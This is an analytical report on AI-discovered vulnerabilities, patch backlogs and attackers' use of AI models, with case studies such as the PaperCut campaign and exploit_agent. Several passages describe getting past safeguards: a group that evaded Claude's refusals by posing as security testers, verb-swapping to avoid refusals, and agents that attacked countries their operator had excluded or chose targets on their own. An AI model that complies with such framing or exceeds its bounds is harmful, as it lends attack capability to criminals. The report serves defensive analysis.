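| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The figure of 217 almost certainly understates the number of fixes. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) don't explain the difference. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, which also suggests an undercount because developers usually publish such an entry once they have a fix.

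The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck, using the ledger, reports only 15 more fixes between early September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period. That is still only about three fixes a day, much the same as over the summer, even though Anthropic was adding entries to the ledger far faster than before.

The ledger omits repairs that Glasswing partners make to their own products. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can't count these repairs. It also omits about 30,000 possible flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet chosen to report. For most flaws it does include, the project's name stays hidden until the disclosure period ends, usually 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch.

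Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The many duplicates are therefore weak evidence for VulnCheck's view that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Garrity offers better evidence for that view, which is that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them.

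Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was also suspicious of the May figures, writing that there was "something fishy about the data". He found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One reader replied that nobody could know this without the data Anthropic was withholding.

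Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws because, it says, they would help attackers. Each ledger entry instead contains a hash, a digital fingerprint of the full report, so anyone can check that the report matches once Anthropic publishes it. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real or serious. Schneier was therefore right that the public couldn't verify most of the claims, but the slow repairs can be explained without assuming anything suspicious, since maintainers say they are overloaded and Anthropic's own counts show the backlog growing.

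### Owners who repair flaws in bulk

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, all found by the same model whose findings were overwhelming volunteers elsewhere. Its developers already knew the code, and *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes Mozilla as saying they had been "working around the clock" on such flaws since February. Firefox installs updates automatically by default, so Mozilla can get a fix to most users without waiting for thousands of companies to schedule the update.

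Microsoft also released more fixes. Its monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). These figures count all of Microsoft's fixes, whoever found the flaws, so they don't measure the effect of AI. They do show that a large, well-staffed company can release about eight times as many fixes as it did a year earlier, though its customers still have to test and install them.

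Code owners don't necessarily need the best model to fix flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because companies were fixing their own code and didn't need to rely on volunteers or coordinated disclosure. The comparison with the open-source rate of three a day is rough, because many companies shared the work and the flaws may have been easier to fix.

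Volunteer maintainers can keep up if the people who find flaws check each one and attach a demonstration before reporting it. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search this way. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This is Cornelißen's own account, and checking each finding limits how many the searchers can report.

### The cost of haste

Installing fixes quickly can itself take systems out of service. In November 2026, a series of outages hit large American organisations within a week, and many people suspected AI or an attack. The organisations gave a variety of causes, as reported by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*:

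| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 November | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing over the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug affecting its internal hardware systems |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | A failure during scheduled maintenance |

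In October, the authorities told organisations to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, publicly attributed only the NSA's outage to security patching, saying that some systems did "not come back up" after the agency patched them. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's classified network was disrupted for three days.

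AI had helped find flaws in PHP, but that doesn't show that it found the one behind the NSA's maintenance. During the outage, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that nobody had yet said whether AI or people had discovered the flaw.

A broader explanation has weaker support. Stanciuc relays a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused that week's outages. The sources said the volume of fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Only the NSA's public explanation clearly matches this account. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage, but it hasn't said what the faulty network fix was for.

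Former security officials have also warned that pressure to repair flaws quickly can cause downtime if organisations aren't careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). An organisation can reduce that danger by testing more or by updating a few machines at a time, but both leave unpatched machines exposed for longer. This delay is also risky because attackers can study a released patch to work out what it repairs.

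### What an extra finding is worth

The value of better elicitation depends on whether the defender has spare repair capacity. The simple search model can show this if it limits how many flaws the maintainer can repair. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and better elicitation raises the share that each side finds from 50% to 80%. The maintainer then finds 160 flaws instead of 100.

| Flaws the maintainer can fix in time | Usable flaws when both find 50% | Usable flaws when both find 80% |
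|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 144 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Everything it finds | 50 | 32 |

If the maintainer can fix only 20 or 100 flaws, its 60 extra findings go onto a waiting list, while the attacker can use new discoveries immediately. Equal improvement in finding flaws then makes users less safe. It makes them safer only if the maintainer can fix at least 138 of the 160 flaws it finds.

The example assumes that the maintainer picks flaws to fix at random. A longer list could help even a small team if the team first repairs the most dangerous flaws, or those that attackers are most likely to find. But choosing well takes skilled people, particularly when the model rates nearly everything as serious.

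An overloaded team would often gain more by using its models to remove duplicates, confirm findings and test patches than by running another search. Money for computing helps only if it goes to this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. If projects spend the credits on more scans without paying anyone to review the results, they may only add to the backlog of unreviewed findings.

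Searching code before release avoids the installation problem, because nobody is running the flawed version yet. For software already in use, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings and requiring more than a password to log in. These matter most to organisations that can't update quickly. A company like Mozilla can turn an extra hour of searching into protection within a release or two, but a hospital that is a year behind on updates gains almost nothing from that hour until it installs the fixes it already has.

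## How much effort real attackers have made

Until everyone has installed a patch, attackers can still use the flaw it repairs. Much of what investigators know about attackers' use of AI comes from this interval, when attackers don't have to discover the flaw themselves. Less is publicly known about attackers who search for unknown flaws, although they are best placed to use the elicitation gap.

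### Google's count of exploited flaws

The broadest data come from *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), in which Google Threat Intelligence Group compared the flaws published each month from January 2025 to August 2026 with those it knew attackers had used. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

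The study separates zero-days, which attackers used before a patch was available, from flaws that already had a public patch. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives monthly averages for the total and for zero-days. The other two rows follow from the study's figures:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
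| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Already patched | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Exploitation of patched flaws nearly tripled and accounted for about 60% of the increase. Attackers also moved towards more dangerous flaws. Those that Google rates high-risk rose from 22% of the total in 2025 to 53% in 2026.

Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have a model analyse patches and published demonstrations than to look for new flaws. This is plausible because a patch shows the model where to look, like the hints in EVMbench. An attacker who starts from a patch can therefore succeed with much less elicitation than one who starts from nothing.

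But Google offers this only as a possibility, and its counts can't show how an attacker built an exploit. By August, attackers also had twice as many newly disclosed flaws to choose from, which could have produced much of the growth without AI. The pattern may not last either, since zero-days jumped to 22 in August.

Attackers can also benefit from the effort that defenders put into elicitation. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. Defenders had already done the search, so attackers only had to exploit the flaw on systems whose owners hadn't yet installed the fix. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

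### The PaperCut campaign

The most detailed account of an AI-assisted attack is *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF*, by GreyNoise, a security company that runs a network of sensors to attract and study attacks. PaperCut, an Australian company, makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, it published an advisory about two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, an apparently Russian-speaking attacker began work on them from an empty workspace.

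The attacker used a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, along with publicly available hacking tools. The agents compared the old and new versions of PaperCut's software and developed exploits. The attacker also built a small practice network with the vulnerable software on it, so the agents could fail without being noticed and see when an exploit worked.

They broke into a real server in Australia less than four hours after the work began, and had full control of that victim's network a little over two hours later. The next morning the attacker started hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of the following day they had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education.

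Most of these break-ins did not go very deep:

| What the attacker achieved | Victims |
|---|---|
| Broke into the PaperCut server | 440 |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 |
| Took secrets from the operating system or network | 147 |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 |

The 12 are about 3% of the total, but this isn't the model's failure rate. GreyNoise says the attacker didn't immediately follow up on every break-in. When the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes.

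Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* adds detail about the scaffold, based on project files that the attacker left behind. One program carried the agents' notes from each session to the next, and another gave the attacker an interface for managing the agents. The agents worked through failures and recorded what was finished and what was blocking them. This counts as elicitation, and it is more elaborate than the simple scaffolds in some published tests.

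The attacker was probably not a novice. GreyNoise had been watching the same internet address since early July, when somebody was using it against products from five other companies. The attacker also had a list of 28 countries to avoid, reused from earlier campaigns. The software stopped at one point to ask for permission to continue, but supervision was loose. The agents broke into nine servers in South Africa and five in Brazil, though both countries were on the list.

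The victims' security explains part of the result. They hadn't installed a fix that was a few days old, which is a common delay. One of the three routes to full control of a network depended on flaws from 2021 that the victim had never patched. Another worked only if the PaperCut server already had control of the network. In at least one case, an ordinary web firewall stopped the attack.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits for the flaws the attacker used within a day of their disclosure. The attacker started later and got no more out of a model for writing exploits than the researchers did. The attack was unusual in using hundreds of agents to apply the exploit to so many organisations so quickly.

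### A system for turning patches into exploits

In November 2026, Google described a framework called exploit_agent that automates the same kind of work. It connects to several models, some from leading developers and some running on the operator's own machines, and continually compares popular web applications before and after each patch. When it finds a likely flaw, it writes an exploit and runs it without human approval.

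Google found the framework and data taken from victims on a server that the operator had left exposed. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first case Google had identified of an attacker automating the whole process, from finding the flaw to gaining access (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack system in use.

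A skilled person still has to build such a system, but once it works, each additional attack takes little human effort. The operator also doesn't need the best available model. Flaws that already have patches are fairly easy targets, so an operator whose model fails on many of them can still find plenty of victims.

Automation can also make attackers easier to detect. According to Riley, the open-source hacking frameworks that some intruders now use leave many traces when they run without restrictions. This may not matter to an attacker who moves through hundreds of print servers in two days, but a spy who wants to stay in one network for a year has more reason to limit what the agents do.

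### Attackers who tried something harder

The case that looks most like repeated sampling involves APT45, a North Korean group. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group sent models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws and check whether exploits worked. It built a collection of exploits that would have been impractical to manage without AI. One agent in the investigation test by Kassianik and colleagues also made thousands of tool calls, so the number of prompts alone doesn't show that APT45 went beyond what evaluators do.

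In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. It bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but SiliconANGLE reports that their own errors probably got in the way. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Investigators inferred from traces in the code, such as a made-up severity score, that a model had helped. The model appears to have performed better than the people using it, and this case comes closest to the fear that attackers will extract abilities nobody has prepared for.

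A Chinese state-backed group made a more ambitious attempt in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group built a framework around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to split each attack into small technical tasks and give them to separate copies of the model. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending the work was legitimate security testing. They targeted about 30 organisations. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

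Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, some security experts doubted that figure. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much labour the attackers saved. A model can do nearly all the work of an attack that ordinary hackers could have carried out without it.

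Some attackers put their effort into getting a model to comply at all. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines prompts recovered from attackers. One person asked a model to build tools for flooding websites with traffic and said they were for testing home-network defences. The model complied, although the prompts suggested little understanding of programming. Another group avoided refusals by replacing threatening verbs with neutral ones. Tricks like these help an attacker catch up with what the model's testers could already do, but not go beyond it.

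### A steady share of a growing total

Counts of exploited flaws may offer some reassurance. VulnCheck, which criticised Project Glasswing, found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws it linked to AI discovery in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that this is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the exploited share of all flaws was still near 1.4% by mid-November. By then the year's total had passed 100,000 flaws, more than twice as many as in 2025.

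The total number of flaws doubled while the share that attackers exploited held steady, so they exploited about twice as many. At 1.4%, for example, they would exploit 700 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 out of 100,000. If a shortage of skilled people had held them to 700, the share would have fallen to 0.7%. Attackers apparently had enough capacity to keep up, whether because AI helped them or because they already had some to spare.

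In the November study of Project Glasswing, however, the large American technology firms' extra disclosures didn't lead to more exploitation. The overall figure also includes makers of neglected routers and old business software, whose customers may be much slower to update.

The 1.4% figure will also probably rise as attackers get to the newer flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that half of the flaws that attackers exploit now have their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. By mid-November, many of the flaws published in the autumn had been public for less than 80 days. When disclosures grow quickly, recent flaws make up more of the total, which lowers the percentage.

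Companies also disagree on what to count. Google reported that attackers had exploited 0.23% of 2026 flaws, about a sixth of VulnCheck's figure. Changes in one company's count over time are therefore more informative than comparisons between companies.

Counts of exploited flaws don't measure damage. The two PaperCut flaws count as two whether attackers used them against one school or 395 organisations. If AI mainly lets attackers use each flaw against more victims, the share of flaws exploited could stay at 1.4% while the harm multiplied.

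### What incident reports can't show

Investigators learn most from attackers who make mistakes. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study another campaign because the attacker's agent accidentally published its own home directory. That attacker had combined a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, an open-source framework. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the operator sent a single instruction and the agent then chose a target itself.

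A careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves investigators far less evidence. It has no account that a developer can inspect, and it may leave no sign on the victim's network that AI was involved. Suppose 90 of 100 attack operations are noisy and investigators detect half of them, while the other ten are careful and investigators detect one in 20. The public record would contain about 45 noisy operations and at most one careful one, which would make careful attackers seem much rarer than they are.

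Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges this problem in a review of zero-days from 2025, saying that its figures cover only the exploitation it tracked and may change as investigators discover older incidents. Google's experts called the criminals' zero-day exploit "the tip of the iceberg", according to TechRadar's *This is the tip of the iceberg*. They may well be right that there are many more cases, but nobody can estimate how many from a single one.

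Commercial interests also affect what becomes public. Google, GreyNoise and Palo Alto Networks all sell security services, and a dramatic AI attack attracts more attention than another theft using an old password. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst for threat intelligence, said that every attacker now uses AI "in some capacity". If he is right, investigators will find AI in nearly every attack, including those that would have succeeded without it.

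To learn how much AI added, an investigator would need to know what the same attackers would have done without it. Criminals were exploiting recently patched software on a large scale long before language models could help. The PaperCut timeline is good evidence that AI made one attacker fast, but it doesn't show how many of the 395 organisations would have escaped a slower one.

### Whether attackers have gone further than evaluators

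Known attackers have mainly used modest capability against many targets. In the PaperCut campaign, hundreds of agents divided at least 440 servers among themselves, so a typical victim got little attention. AISI, by contrast, spent heavily on repeated attempts at a single practice network. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking, whereas GreyNoise describes no sign that the PaperCut attacker trained the DeepSeek model.

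Published tests such as BountyBench had already shown that models could exploit many flaws once they knew where to look, so the campaign didn't reveal an ability that evaluators had missed. The attacker's elicitation gap on that kind of task may have been close to zero or even negative.

The largest known effort by AI agents to break into a real organisation happened during an evaluation, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents ran on a leading developer's models with reduced safeguards, and had a far larger computing budget than most criminals could afford. No publicly known attacker has clearly matched that combination.

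This judgement is much firmer for criminals than for states. Criminals who attack hundreds of organisations at once eventually attract attention, and many have exposed their own tools. Intelligence agencies can search for much longer, and they would try to keep secret any flaw they found and how they found it. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an edge in long, targeted operations. The cases from China and North Korea show that state-backed groups use these models, but they don't show the limit of what such groups can get from them.

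The number of attacks is a poor measure of the elicitation gap. Attackers can do more damage by running a model against more unpatched systems, without extracting any more ability from it. They could also extract much more ability without causing a visible rise in attacks, if they used it sparingly.
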